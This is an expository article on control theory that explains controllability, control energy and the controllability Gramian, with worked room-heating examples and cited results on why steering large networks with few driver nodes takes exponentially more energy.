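# Control energy and the controllability Gramian as measures of steering capacity

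## From whether a system can be steered to how much effort it takes

Control theory, a branch of engineering and mathematics, studies how to change a system's behaviour over time by applying external signals. Engineers developed it for engines, aircraft and circuits, and researchers now apply its simplest models to power grids, brains and social networks. A system is controllable if some input, however large, can drive it from any state to any other in finite time. A controllable system may still take more effort to steer than anyone can supply. Control energy, the total of the squared inputs, measures that effort, and a matrix called the controllability Gramian, written W, gives the least energy needed to reach each state.

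The engineer and mathematician Rudolf Kalman gave the subject its modern form. In *Lectures on Controllability and Observability* (1968), he dated the first conscious steps to formalise it, which were his own, to 1959.

### State, input and the two matrices

The state of a system, written x, is the list of numbers that describes it at a given moment. Kalman (1963), in *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems*, defined it more exactly as the least information about a system's past needed to predict the past's effect on the future. For a set of moving particles, the state consists of their positions and momenta, and the inputs, written u, are the forces that act on them.

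A flat with two adjoining rooms makes a simpler example. Let the state be two numbers, the degrees by which the near room and the far room are warmer than the air outdoors. Every hour each room keeps half of its own excess warmth and picks up a fifth of its neighbour's. The near room also has a unit that can heat or cool it by u degrees in the hour. So

near(t+1) = 0.5 near(t) + 0.2 far(t) + u(t)

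far(t+1) = 0.2 near(t) + 0.5 far(t)

Engineers write both lines as one:

x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t)

The system matrix A describes how the rooms evolve by themselves. Here it is [0.5 0.2; 0.2 0.5], where semicolons separate rows. The input matrix B describes where and how strongly the input enters. Here it is [1; 0], because the unit acts only on the near room. In a network, each node contributes one number to the state, and the entry of A in row i and column j is the strength with which node j affects node i. The nodes that receive an input directly are called driver nodes.

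In continuous time, the same model gives the state's rate of change as dx/dt = Ax + Bu. Liu and Barabási (2016), in *Control Principles of Complex Networks*, illustrate it with a stick balanced on a palm. The state is the sideways position and velocity of the stick's top, and the input is the position of the hand. While the stick is nearly upright, its top accelerates at (g/L) times the sideways distance from the hand to the top, where g is gravity and L is the stick's length. This gives A = [0 1; g/L 0] and B = [0; −g/L]. The true equation contains sines and cosines, so the linear one holds only near the upright position. Most real systems are also nonlinear, but Liu and Barabási defend the linear model as the necessary first step. The linear model also fits some systems directly, such as a group whose members move towards agreement, where each member's state is an opinion.

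### Kalman's yes-or-no test

Suppose both rooms start at the outdoor temperature. After two hours the state is ABu(0) + Bu(1), so the reachable states are the combinations of the two columns B and AB. Each further hour adds another column, first A²B, then A³B and so on. For a state of n numbers, blocks after the n-th add no new reachable states, because Aⁿ and all higher powers of A are combinations of the lower ones (the Cayley–Hamilton theorem). This gives Kalman's test: the system is controllable exactly when the matrix [B, AB, …, Aⁿ⁻¹B] has rank n, meaning that its columns span all n dimensions.

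The flat passes the test because B, which is (1, 0), and AB, which is (0.5, 0.2), point in different directions. Stanford's *Controllability and state transfer* (2003), a lecture for engineering students, describes a system that fails, in which two equal masses are joined by a spring and a damper and the only input is the tension between them. That input can push the masses apart or pull them together, but no internal force can move their common centre of mass, so the rank is two instead of the required four.

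The rank test does not measure how much effort steering takes. Suppose that after two hours the far room must be one degree above the outdoor temperature and the near room back at it. The unit must heat by 5 degrees in the first hour and cool by 2.5 in the second. If the wall is then insulated so that a fiftieth of the warmth passes through instead of a fifth, the unit must heat by 50 degrees and cool by 25, which no household unit can manage. The rank is two in both cases, because rank counts every dimension the input can reach, however weakly the input acts along it. Lindmark and Altafini (2016), in *Minimum energy control for complex networks*, call controllability a yes/no concept that takes no account of effort.

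In large networks, even the yes-or-no answer to whether the system can be steered becomes doubtful. The rank test raises A to high powers, and Liu and Barabási point out that the resulting entries can be so large or so small that rounding errors determine the computed rank.

In the 1970s the control theorist C.-T. Lin introduced structural controllability, which avoids the numerical trouble by ignoring the sizes of the entries and using only the pattern of links. If a network is controllable for one choice of link strengths, it is controllable for almost every choice. Pasqualetti, Zampieri and Bullo (2013) note in *Controllability Metrics, Limitations and Algorithms for Complex Networks* that if every node can reach every other along the links and also has a link to itself, almost any choice of strengths makes the network controllable from any single node.

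Cowan, Chastain and colleagues (2011), in *Nodal dynamics, not degree distributions, determine the structural controllability of complex networks*, reached a similar result in reply to a *Nature* paper by Yang-Yu Liu and colleagues, which had concluded that many real networks need a large share of their nodes as drivers. Liu and colleagues had assumed that a node left alone keeps its value forever, but most real nodes do not, since proteins degrade, animals die and neurons return to baseline. Once each node has its own rate of decay, one input signal is enough, provided it feeds a set of nodes from which all the others can be reached. In the simplest case, the input connects to every node. If all the links between nodes are removed and every node has a different decay rate, the nodes respond differently to the same signal, so a suitable signal can bring each to its own target. By Lin's theorem,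 what holds for this one choice of link strengths and decay rates holds for almost all. Cowan and colleagues call their own result true but "neither reasonable nor practical", and argue that it is better to ask whether a system is almost uncontrollable.

*The paradox of controlling complex networks* (2015) reports tests on many structurally controllable real networks, most of which would take enormous energy to steer. Because nearly every network passes the test for structural controllability, the test cannot identify those that could be steered in practice.

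### Control energy and the Gramian

Control energy is the sum of the squared inputs over the time allowed, u(0)² + u(1)² + …, or the integral of the squared input in continuous time. If there are several inputs, their squares are added. The name comes from engineering. Liu and Barabási give the example of a voltage source driving a simple circuit, where the integral of the squared voltage is proportional to the energy the circuit dissipates. A rocket's fuel use, by contrast, depends on the size of the thrust rather than its square. In biological and social systems, where the quantity is not physical energy, *Spectrum of Controlling and Observing Complex Networks* (2015) treats it as the amount of effort that control requires.

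Squaring the inputs gives a lower total energy to plans that spread the effort over time and over inputs. One input of 2 has an energy of 4, while two inputs of 1 have a total energy of 2. Squaring also makes the minimum-energy plan easy to find.

Stack the inputs for T steps into one long list U, latest first, and write C for the matrix [B, AB, …, Aᵀ⁻¹B], where the superscript is the power T−1. From rest, the state at time T is CU. With enough steps there are many schedules U that hit the same target x. Consider this one, where a prime marks the transpose (rows turned into columns):

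U* = C′(CC′)⁻¹x

U* reaches the target because CU* = CC′(CC′)⁻¹x = x. Any other schedule that reaches it can be written as U* + V, where V is a nonzero list of inputs whose effects cancel out by time T, so CV = 0. V is at right angles to U*, because U*′V = x′(CC′)⁻¹CV = 0. By Pythagoras, the energy of U* + V is therefore the energy of U* plus the energy of V, so U* is the least-energy input.

The matrix CC′ in the middle of this argument is the controllability Gramian:

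W = BB′ + A(BB′)A′ + A²(BB′)(A′)² + … (T terms)

Each term records what remains, at the deadline, of an input that entered a given number of steps before it. Putting U* into the formula for energy gives

least energy = x′W⁻¹x

and the input at step t is B′(A′)ᵏW⁻¹x, where k = T−1−t is the number of steps still to go after it. In continuous time the sum becomes an integral, W = ∫ e^(Aτ)BB′e^(A′τ)dτ from 0 to T, in which the matrix e^(Aτ) carries a state forward by a time τ without input. The energy formula stays the same. (Some writers, Lindmark and Altafini among them, call W the reachability Gramian.)

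The Gramian W is invertible exactly when the system is controllable within the time allowed. Kalman's 1963 paper gives a controllability criterion based on the rank of W alongside the more familiar one. Measuring how much effort steering takes requires looking at the size of W as well as its rank.

A room that loses half its warmth every hour follows x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + u(t). It starts at the outdoor temperature (x = 0) and should be one degree warmer after two steps (x = 1). Here A = 0.5 and B = 1, so W = 1 + 0.5² = 1.25 and W⁻¹ = 0.8. The least-energy inputs are 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 at the first step and 0.8 at the second. With these inputs, the room is 0.4 degrees above the outdoor temperature after the first step, keeps 0.2 degrees of that warmth, gains 0.8 and reaches 1. The energy is 0.4² + 0.8² = 0.16 + 0.64 = 0.8, which equals 1 × W⁻¹ × 1.

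Other schedules reach the same temperature but use more control energy. Waiting and then heating by a full degree uses 1, and equal inputs of two thirds use about 0.89. Heating only in the first hour takes an input of 2 and uses 4. The best schedule does most of the heating late, when less of the heat leaks away, but does some earlier because squaring makes large inputs use disproportionately more energy. The minimum energy for a target twice as far away is four times as large, 3.2.

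If the system doesn't start from rest, the same formula applies to the gap between the target and the state the system would have drifted to without control. A room that starts one degree warm would drift to 0.25 degrees in two hours. Having it end at 1 degree instead means closing a gap of 0.75, which takes energy of 0.75² × 0.8 = 0.45.

### Easy and hard directions

With more than one number in the state, the energy depends on the direction of travel as well as the distance. For the flat with two rooms and two hours, W = [1.25 0.1; 0.1 0.04], and the formula gives these costs:

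| Target (near room, far room) | Input in hour 1 | Input in hour 2 | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 5 | −1.5 | 27.25 |
| (0, 1) | 5 | −2.5 | 31.25 |

Warming the far room alone takes about thirty times as much energy as warming the near room alone. It also takes more than warming both, since the unit must use energy to remove the warmth it sent through the near room. The insulated wall cuts the leakage to a tenth and raises the energy needed to warm the far room alone a hundredfold, from 31.25 to 3,125, yet the result of the rank test is the same.

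The states that one unit of energy can reach, those for which x′W⁻¹x is at most 1, fill an ellipse, or an ellipsoid in more dimensions. Its axes lie along the eigenvectors of W, the directions that the matrix stretches without turning. Each eigenvalue is the factor by which W stretches the matching direction, and Stanford's *Controllability and Observability* (2001) gives the length of each half-axis as the square root of its eigenvalue. Moving one unit along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ takes 1/λ units of energy.

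For the flat, the eigenvalues are about 1.26 and 0.032. The long half-axis measures 1.12 and points almost exactly at the near room. The short one measures 0.18 and points towards a warm far room with a slightly cooled near one, the combination that takes the most energy to produce, at 31.5 units per degree. *On Submodularity and Controllability in Complex Dynamical Networks* (Summers, Cortesi and Lygeros, 2014) applies the same reading to whole power grids, where large eigenvalues mark the directions that inputs can reach with little energy and small ones mark those that inputs barely reach.

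An n-dimensional system has n such eigenvalues, and any single score for "how controllable" it is must summarize them. The eigenvalues also depend on the units of the state. If the far room's temperature is in Fahrenheit and the near room's is in Celsius, the ellipse changes shape, although the energy needed to produce any given pair of temperatures stays the same. Whether the system is controllable does not depend on the units, as Kalman stressed.

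### The Lyapunov equation, and what fails without stability

A system is stable if, left alone, it settles back to rest. In discrete time this means that every eigenvalue of A is smaller than 1 in size, and in continuous time that every eigenvalue has a negative real part. Old inputs then fade, the terms of W shrink geometrically, and the sum converges even if the time allowed is unlimited. Nobody has to add up infinitely many terms to find it. Multiplying the whole series by A on the left and A′ on the right shifts each term one place along, so that only the first, BB′, goes missing:

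W − AWA′ = BB′

This is the Lyapunov equation. Its continuous counterpart is AW + WA′ + BB′ = 0. Both are linear in the entries of W, and Summers and colleagues point to specialised algorithms that solve them for large networks. For the single room the equation is W − 0.25W = 1, so W = 4/3, and the least energy needed to warm the room by one degree, with no deadline, is 0.75. In the flat, removing the deadline reduces the least energy needed to warm only the far room from 31.25 to about 10.1. The energy stays above zero because, in a stable system, reaching any state other than rest takes some energy.

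Suppose instead that the state doubles at each step without input, so x(t+1) = 2x(t) + u(t). The series for W is now 1 + 4 + 16 + …, which has no finite sum. The Lyapunov equation, W − 4W = 1, still has the solution W = −1/3, but this cannot be a Gramian because a sum of squares cannot be negative. In the borderline case A = 1, where the state neither grows nor decays without input, the equation becomes 0 = 1 and has no solution. Software that solves the equation without first checking for stability may therefore return a matrix that does not measure control energy.

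The inverse of W converges even when W grows without bound. In the doubling system, W is 5 after two steps and 349,525 after ten, so the energy needed to reach 1 falls from 0.2 to about three millionths, and it approaches zero as the number of steps increases. As Stanford puts it, the input gives the state "a little kick", and the instability carries it the rest of the way. Designers of highly manoeuvrable aircraft make them unstable on purpose for this reason.

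Lindmark and Altafini separate the energy needed to leave rest from the energy needed to return to it, and systems that need less of one need more of the other. Returning the doubling system from 1 to 0 takes 3.2 units of energy in two steps and never less than 3, however many steps are allowed, while the stable room returns by itself. A balanced stick is easy to knock over but hard to keep upright, so a measure that counts only the energy to leave rest would wrongly rate it as very easy to steer.

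There are several ways to define the Gramian W for unstable systems. The simplest is to fix a finite time horizon T, for which W exists whether or not the system is stable. One can also define W through the system's response at each frequency; *From resolvent to Gramians* (2023) notes that this definition holds for unstable systems as long as no eigenvalue lies exactly on the stability boundary. *The trouble with imaginary eigenvalues. Optimal control, controllability, frequency response* (2020) follows a 1999 construction by Zhou, Salomon and Wu, which splits the system into stable and unstable parts and solves a Lyapunov equation for each, with time reversed for the unstable part. Lindmark and Altafini combine their two kinds of control energy in much the same way.

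The most recent proposal shows that the choice of repair matters. Umezu and Sato (2026), in *Infinite-horizon controllability scores for linear time-invariant systems*, ask how best to divide a fixed total input strength among the nodes of a network, and rescale each part of W by its own rate of growth so that the matrix converges. For any finite horizon, the rescaling leaves the best division unchanged. But as the horizon grows to infinity, the division that minimises average energy comes to depend only on the stable part, so it can give nothing to a node that is needed to steer an unstable part. Their alternative score, based on the volume of the reachable ellipsoid, takes every part into account.

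### Whose inputs

Summers and colleagues show that the Gramian W of a system with several inputs is the sum of the Gramians that each input would give alone, which follows directly from the definition of W. Suppose a thermostat program runs a second unit in the far room while the tenant controls the first. Over two hours, the tenant alone can warm the near room by a degree for 1 unit of energy and the far room for 31.25. For the program, these figures are reversed. Together they can warm either room for about 0.79. The Gramian shows that the two have equal total capacity but that each can warm a different room more easily. People and software now act side by side on markets, public agencies and online platforms, whose states have far more than two dimensions and whose inputs are much less evenly matched. If a model of such a system existed, W might help to determine how much steering capacity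 people have and how much automated systems have, which is otherwise hard even to state precisely.

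## Why few inputs make a large network expensive to steer

An input at one node of a network reaches the other nodes only through the links, and it usually weakens on the way. Pasqualetti and colleagues illustrate this with a line of n nodes in which only the first receives an input. At each step every node hands half of its value to the next node and keeps nothing, so

x₁(t+1) = u(t), and xᵢ(t+1) = 0.5xᵢ₋₁(t) for every later node.

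In a line of ten nodes where only the first receives input and each link halves the signal, bringing the last node to 1 while the others end at 0 takes an input of 2⁹ = 512. The energy is the square of the input, or 262,144. In a line of 20 nodes, the input must be 524,288 and the energy is about 275 billion. The line's Gramian is diagonal, with entries 1, 1/4, 1/16 and so on. Its smallest eigenvalue, 2^(−2n+2) for n nodes, belongs to the last node, so each added node quadruples the worst-case energy. Allowing more than n steps doesn't reduce the energy, because every input has left the line after n steps. The line still passes Kalman's rank test for controllability at any length.

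### A bound for every stable symmetric network

The line has only one route from the driver to each node, and one might hope that richer networks are easier to steer. Pasqualetti and colleagues prove that the same kind of growth occurs in every stable symmetric network, however dense. In a symmetric network each link is equally strong in both directions. Let n be the number of nodes, m the number of drivers and ρ the largest eigenvalue of A in absolute size, which is the fraction that the slowest-fading pattern keeps from one step to the next. Then, for any time horizon,

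smallest eigenvalue of W ≤ ρ^(2k) / (1 − ρ²),

where k is n/m, rounded up, minus one. The worst-case energy is the inverse of the smallest eigenvalue, so it grows at least exponentially with n/m.

In each time step, m drivers can add at most m new directions to the set of reachable states. The last k steps before the deadline therefore supply at most km directions, which is fewer than n, so the inputs in those steps have no effect in at least one direction. Any movement in that direction must come from earlier inputs, which have passed through A at least k times. In a symmetric network, each pass multiplies a state's length by at most ρ. Since W depends on the squares of these lengths, the latest of the earlier steps contributes at most ρ^(2k) to it in that direction, the step before contributes at most ρ^(2k+2), and so on. Summing this series gives the bound.

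For ρ = 0.9, the bound gives these figures:

| Drivers among 100 nodes | Drivers among 1,000 nodes | Worst-case energy is at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 218 million |
| 2 | 20 | 5,800 |
| 5 | 50 | 10.4 |
| 10 | 100 | 1.3 |

The true energy can be much higher than the bound. Pasqualetti and colleagues compared the bound with the true value for the best possible choice of drivers in a ring of 20 nodes, and found that the bound becomes more conservative as ρ rises.

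The bound also gives the minimum number of drivers needed to keep energy within a fixed limit. If every state of unit size must be reachable with at most 100 units of energy and ρ is 0.9, at least 3.3% of the nodes must be drivers, whatever the size of the network. Raising the limit to a million units lowers this minimum only to 1.3%. The number of drivers must therefore grow in proportion to the network to keep energy bounded, even though one driver is usually enough for structural controllability.

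It is harder to prove that a fixed share of drivers is also enough. Pasqualetti and colleagues found networks in which it is. In *On the Role of Network Centrality in the Controllability of Complex Networks*, Bof, Baggio and Zampieri (2015) considered the general claim intuitive but left it open.

### How many directions are expensive

The smallest eigenvalue describes only the worst direction, and an exponential worst case would matter little if all the other directions took little energy. In *Spectrum of Controlling and Observing Complex Networks*, Gang Yan and colleagues examined the whole range of eigenvalues for stable undirected networks with unlimited control time.

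When every node is a driver, the energy needed in each eigen-direction is twice the rate at which the state decays along that direction by itself. In networks with a few highly connected nodes, such as airline routes or the internet, most directions then take little energy and a few take more. Even the largest of these energies typically grows more slowly than the number of nodes.

With a single driver, the number of directions at each energy level is inversely proportional to the energy, so every tenfold range of energy, from 1 to 10 or from a billion to 10 billion, contains about the same number of directions. In the real networks that Yan and colleagues tested, the largest energy grew as e^N, where N is the number of nodes. The energies spread over more than a hundred orders of magnitude, so high-energy directions are common.

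Between these extremes, the energies fall into bands. There are two bands if half the nodes are drivers and four if a quarter are. The lowest-energy band contains as many directions as there are drivers, and each further band multiplies the energy by roughly the same factor. The highest energy therefore grows as e^(N/N_D), where N_D is the number of drivers. The bound depends on N/N_D in the same way, and the bands match the count in its proof, where m drivers make at most m new directions reachable per step.

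The energy needed within the lowest-energy band hardly varies with the number of drivers. Someone who controls five nodes in a network of a thousand can therefore move its state quite easily in about five directions, but needs rapidly increasing energy to move it in the other 995. Yan and colleagues suggest that this may protect some systems from undesirable states. Gene regulation and the control of movement, for instance, need only a few dimensions of a very large state space.

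The same mathematics limits what an observer can learn from a few nodes. Yan and colleagues show that when someone estimates a network's whole state from noisy measurements at certain nodes, the variance of the estimate in each direction equals the energy needed to steer the network in that direction from the same nodes. A controller that can measure and steer only through the same few nodes would therefore be least certain about the state in the directions that take the most energy to change.

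### Distance from driver to target

The ratio of nodes to drivers predicts the typical control energy, but the energy can differ greatly between two sets of drivers and targets of the same size. In *Control Distance and Energy Scaling of Complex Networks*, Klickstein and Sorrentino (2018) trace much of this difference to distance, the number of links on the shortest path from a driver to a target.

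They solved the case of an endless line with links in both directions. Each node loses value at rate p and receives from each neighbour at rate f times the neighbour's value. If the driver receives a single unit impulse, a node ℓ links away has the value e^(−pt)I_ℓ(2ft) after time t, where I_ℓ is a standard function called the modified Bessel function. Adding up the squares of this response over time gives the node's diagonal entry in W, so the least energy needed to bring that node to 1, with the others free to end anywhere, is

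1 / ∫ e^(−2pt) I_ℓ(2ft)² dt.

The energy grows exponentially with ℓ, and faster when the nodes decay faster.

Klickstein and Sorrentino compared this formula with the energies for pairs of nodes in three kinds of artificial network of 300 nodes and in the northern European power grid. The formula estimated the highest energy at each distance well in two of the artificial networks, and rarely fell below the highest energy in the power grid. In the third artificial network, where every node has exactly three links, its estimates were much too high at long distances. Most pairs needed around a tenth of the predicted energy, because several short routes usually connect two nodes and their effects add up.

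When there are many targets, the few farthest from any driver account for most of the control energy. This explains why random choices of drivers and targets give such different energies. *Energy Scaling with Control Distance in Complex Networks* (2018) reports more accurate predictions when the scaling law includes distance as well as the number of targets.

### Controllable networks that computers fail to steer

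The formula for the minimum-energy input contains the inverse of W, and computing that inverse magnifies rounding errors by roughly the condition number of W, the ratio of its largest eigenvalue to its smallest. Sun and Motter (2013), in *Controllability transition and nonlocality in network control*, tested how this affects linear networks known to be controllable. They generated random networks, chose drivers at random, computed the minimum-energy input and checked whether the computed state ended within a millionth of its target.

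Although one driver was theoretically enough to control every network, the calculation almost always failed when fewer than about a fifth of the nodes were drivers. Above that share, the success rate rose steeply to nearly 100%. In larger networks, the transition was sharper and came at a slightly higher share of drivers. Standard arithmetic carries about 16 digits, so a calculation that must be accurate to 10⁻⁶ should begin to fail at a condition number of about 10¹⁰, which agrees with the simulations.

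Computing with more digits helps little, because removing drivers raises the condition number exponentially, while each extra digit raises the tolerable condition number only tenfold. The rank test does not reveal the problem either. Sun and Motter constructed a one-way chain in which each node's value grows at a rate equal to the previous node's value. The chain's Kalman matrix is the identity, which is perfectly conditioned, yet over a fixed time the condition number of W grows exponentially with the length of the chain.

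The arithmetic fails because small errors in the input produce large errors in the final state. This sensitivity also affects the steering of real networks, where measurements and actuators are far less precise than 16 digits. *The paradox of controlling complex networks*, by Yu-Zhong Chen and colleagues, therefore treats measurement error and rounding error alike, and calls a network practically controllable only if its condition number is small enough for the available precision.

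A common workaround hides how much energy some directions take. *Persistent homology broadens the controllable subspace in human structural connectomes* (2026) compares sets of one to five driver nodes in maps of the brain's wiring and adds 10⁻⁵ to every eigenvalue of W before computing any score. This keeps the calculation stable but caps the computed energy for any direction at 100,000 units.

Sun and Motter also found that the paths to nearby targets can be very long. A car moving forwards at a steady speed must stop, reverse and accelerate forwards again to reach a point a metre behind it at the same speed. Similarly, a node that receives no input changes only through its neighbours, so if they are currently pushing it up, lowering it slightly requires first reversing their values. In networks of 100 nodes with 15 drivers, the average path to a target 0.01 away was about 100,000 long.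 If the linear model is only an approximation near one state, such a path leaves the region where the approximation holds.

### The fewest drivers are too few

Much research on network control has looked for the smallest set of drivers. Ballotta, Joseph and colleagues (2026) call this the minimal controllability problem in *Sparsity in control problems*, and list the energy needed for control with those drivers as a further question.

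Chen and colleagues show that a network with enough drivers for structural controllability can still be impractical to control. They generated directed random networks, used the standard algorithm to find the fewest drivers that structural controllability allows, and calculated how often W had a workable condition number. They also varied how often links pointed from less connected nodes to more connected ones. Networks needed the fewest drivers when links pointed each way about equally often, and workable networks were rarest around that setting. At the lowest point, about one in ten networks was workable with an average of four links per node, and almost none were with six or eight.

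The proposed explanation for why few inputs require so much energy is the length of "control chains". The algorithm assigns each driver a chain of nodes to steer, so fewer drivers mean longer chains. A one-way chain of more than seven nodes has a condition number above 10¹². Even among the workable networks, the energy distribution fell off only as the energy to the power −1.5, so extreme cases dominate any average. Adding a few inputs at well-chosen nodes shortened the chains and sharply reduced the energy.

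Pasqualetti and colleagues found a similar threshold in models of a power grid, a network of researchers and an epidemic. As they added drivers, the smallest eigenvalue of W stayed tiny and then rose abruptly. A campaign that adds inputs one at a time might therefore gain little ability to reach difficult states until it passes such a threshold.

### Directed networks that amplify

The bound for symmetric networks assumes that every step shrinks every state. A directed network can be stable and still enlarge some states before they fade. If each link in the line of nodes doubles the signal instead of halving it, the line remains stable because every input leaves it after n steps. Driving the last node of ten then takes an input of 1/512 instead of 512. The first node needs the most energy, one unit, however long the line is.

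Amplification of this kind requires a non-normal matrix, one for which AA′ and A′A differ. Its eigenvectors are not all at right angles, so a combination of patterns that each fade can grow before it fades. Pasqualetti and colleagues extend their bound to many non-normal networks, but the extended bound contains an extra factor that grows as the eigenvectors get closer to parallel. When that factor is large, the bound no longer rules out control with little energy.

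Unequal links alone do not let a few drivers steer a large network with little energy. Pasqualetti and colleagues describe a line in which each link is four times as strong in one direction as in the other, but the stronger direction alternates from link to link. For an energy budget of 100, by their formula, at least 13% of the nodes must still be drivers. The doubling line avoids this requirement because all its strong links point away from the driver. Sun and Motter's one-way chain, by contrast, is difficult to control precisely even though no link weakens the signal, because each node blurs the signal by accumulating its predecessor's value over time instead of passing it on intact.

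*The role of non-normality for control energy reduction in network controllability problems* (Lindmark and Altafini, 2018) uses the direction of flow to choose driver nodes. For each node, it calculates how strongly an impulse there would excite the rest of the network and how strongly impulses at the other nodes would excite it. Net contributors excite the network more than it excites them, and making the strongest ones drivers lowers both the average and the worst-case energy. Nodes that receive little also make good drivers because they are hard to steer through other nodes. A node with no incoming links must be a driver if the whole network is to be controllable.

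A network that amplifies one controller's input at a node also amplifies input from anyone else with access to that node. It amplifies random shocks there by the same amount because, as Lindmark and Altafini point out, W is also the covariance matrix of the state when the drivers receive random noise of unit variance.

### Networks made of clusters

Many networks consist of dense groups with few links between them. Pasqualetti and colleagues show that such networks can be easier to steer if every node with a link to another group is a driver. These drivers cancel the signals arriving from other groups, so each group can be steered as if it were isolated. The total energy then depends on the group that is hardest to steer and on the strength of the links between groups, not on the number of groups.

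In tests on rings divided into groups of equal size, with a driver at each end of every group, the worst-case energy stayed constant as the number of groups grew. It did not stay constant when the same number of drivers were placed at random.

Yan and colleagues rewired real networks at random, keeping each node's number of links but destroying the clusters, and found that the distribution of energies hardly changed. This is compatible with the findings of Pasqualetti and colleagues, because their method depends on the position of the drivers as well as on the clusters. Their method also still needs a number of drivers proportional to the size of the network. In groups of four nodes with two drivers each, half of all nodes are drivers, and if the groups grow while the number of drivers stays the same, the energy rises steeply again.

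### Steering only some of the nodes

Often only a few nodes matter and the rest may end anywhere, but the results for the worst direction all assume that someone might want to set every node at once. In the two-room flat, warming the far room by one degree in two hours takes 31.25 units of energy if the near room must end at the outdoor temperature. If the near room may end at any temperature, the tenant can heat it by 5 degrees in the first hour and do nothing in the second, which takes 25 units. Lindmark and Altafini show that, in general, the least energy needed to bring node i to 1 when the other nodes may end anywhere is 1 divided by the i-th diagonal entry of W.

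For several targets, one keeps only their rows and columns of W and inverts this smaller matrix. Klickstein, Shirin and Sorrentino (2016), in *Energy Scaling of Targeted Optimal Control of Complex Networks*, show that dropping a target never raises the worst-case energy. In their three-node example, setting all three nodes takes 382 units of energy and setting one takes 66.3. In larger simulated networks, where about half the nodes were drivers, the logarithm of the worst-case energy on average fell linearly as the share of nodes targeted decreased. The reduction was largest in networks with few, very unevenly distributed links, which are also the hardest to steer as a whole.

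Partial control can succeed even where full control is impossible. *Energy cost for target control of complex networks* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2019) describes a four-node network in which two nodes have identical links to the driver and no other links. When the network starts from rest, these two nodes always have the same value, so no input can set them separately, but an input can still steer three of the four nodes to any values. Duan and colleagues also found that the energy needed to steer target sets of the same size can differ by several orders of magnitude.

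Having fewer target nodes reduces the energy needed for steering mainly when it removes targets far from the input or the need to set neighbouring nodes to very different values. In the line that halves its signal at each step, steering the tenth node takes 262,144 units of energy even if the other nine are not targets.

### Which assumptions a social network may break

The exponential result can still hold in a system that does not settle down by itself. *Energy cost for controlling complex networks* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2018) shows that if even one pattern in an undirected network decays, the worst-case energy levels off above zero, however much time is allowed. It approaches zero only if no pattern decays.

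In the simplest models of opinion, a common opinion persists indefinitely while disagreements fade. Suppose 100 people sit in a ring and each repeatedly averages their opinion with those of their two neighbours. By the general bound of Pasqualetti and colleagues, at least 16 of them must be drivers for every pattern of opinions of unit size to be reachable with at most 100 units of energy. With only two drivers, reaching the hardest pattern takes more than 10²³ units. The hardest patterns involve sharp differences between neighbours, which averaging quickly removes.

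Changing only the average opinion is much easier. Averaging around the ring preserves the total, so each unit of input permanently raises the total by one. Raising the average of 100 people by one therefore requires inputs that add up to 100. If two drivers spread these evenly over 100 steps, each input is 0.5 and the total energy is 50. With n people, m drivers and T steps, the energy is n²/(mT), which grows with the square of the group's size rather than exponentially. Many social outcomes, such as a vote share or a market's total demand, are totals of this kind, and the worst-case energy greatly overstates the difficulty of changing them.

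Symmetry is another doubtful assumption, since a broadcaster influences many people who do not influence the broadcaster. Bof and colleagues extend the bound to directed networks with non-negative links. When people form opinions by averaging, their formula multiplies the bound by the most influential person's weight in the eventual consensus divided by the least influential person's weight. The network is hard to steer from a few nodes if everyone has similar weight. If the weights differ enormously, the bound is too loose to rule out low-energy control, although simulations suggest that unequal influence alone does not make a network easy to steer.

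Their bound also weakens if disagreements fade more and more slowly as the network grows. In the random networks they studied, the rate of fading does not approach zero. In one kind, where newcomers tend to link to well-connected nodes, the number of drivers must grow at least in proportion to n/log n to keep the energy bounded. In a three-dimensional grid, where distant regions take longer to agree as the grid grows, the bound requires only that the number of drivers grow at least about as fast as the cube root of n. In a two-dimensional grid, it sets no minimum growth rate. A society with isolated communities may resemble the grids more than the random networks, so the theorem may not settle how many drivers such a society needs.

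Other features of social life make steering harder than it is in the linear model. An opinion on a scale from 0 to 10 cannot follow a path that swings to 100,000 and back, so some states that take a lot of energy to reach in the model may be impossible to reach in reality.

Of the model's assumptions, the number of drivers may vary most between those who try to influence a network. A campaigner usually reaches a few nodes, while a program that ranks every member's feed acts on all of them. In the symmetric network of 100 nodes with ρ = 0.9, doubling the strength with which a single driver's input enters reduces the energy to a quarter. Adding a second driver lowers the bound on the worst-case energy from 218 million to 5,800, nearly 40,000-fold. When two parties act on the same network, the number of nodes each can drive may therefore matter far more than how strongly it can act on them.

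## How the time allowed changes the energy needed

Someone who cannot add drivers to a network may still be able to steer it more slowly. Extra time never raises the least energy needed to reach a given state from rest. If a schedule of inputs reaches the state in T steps, the same schedule works in T + 1 steps when it is preceded by one step with no input, during which the system stays at rest. The same result follows from the formula for the least energy, x′W⁻¹x. Each extra step adds a term to the sum that makes up W. Each term is a matrix multiplied by its own transpose, so it cannot be negative in any direction. W therefore grows or stays the same in every direction, and x′W⁻¹x falls or stays the same.

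According to a Stanford lecture, reaching a state "more leisurely" takes less energy. Its example is a system with two state variables and one input, whose two modes shrink to 95% and 80% of their size at each step. Reaching the state (1, 1) takes about 9.2 units of energy in two steps and 5.7 in three. It takes at least about 1.8 units however many steps are allowed.

### How much waiting saves

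The saving depends on how long the system retains the effect of an input. Take a state of one number that keeps a fraction a of its value at each step, so x(t+1) = ax(t) + u(t). Its Gramian is 1 + a² + a⁴ + … with T terms, and the least energy needed to reach 1 from rest is

(1 − a²) / (1 − a^(2T)).

| Steps allowed | Energy if half persists | Energy if 99% persists |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.51 |
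| 10 | 0.75 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 0.75 | 0.023 |
| No limit | 0.75 | 0.020 |

Suppose one system retains half of its state from each step to the next and another retains 99%. Over a single step, both need the same energy. Over many steps, the second system can spread the effort across many small inputs, but in the first, inputs made long before the deadline contribute almost nothing. The first system therefore comes within 1% of its minimum energy after 4 steps, while the second takes 230. If a system retains all of its state, the energy needed over T steps is 1/T, which approaches zero as T grows.

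### Short deadlines

At the other extreme, moving quickly can take a great deal of energy when the input acts through several stages. Suppose a cart starts at rest and must be at rest again one metre away after T seconds, and the input is its acceleration. The input changes the speed and the speed changes the position, an arrangement engineers call a chain of two integrators. The least energy needed is 12/T³. The best input starts at 6/T² and falls steadily to −6/T², so the cart speeds up for the first half of the time and slows down for the second. If the input instead sets how fast the acceleration changes, the chain has three stages and the least energy is 720/T⁵.

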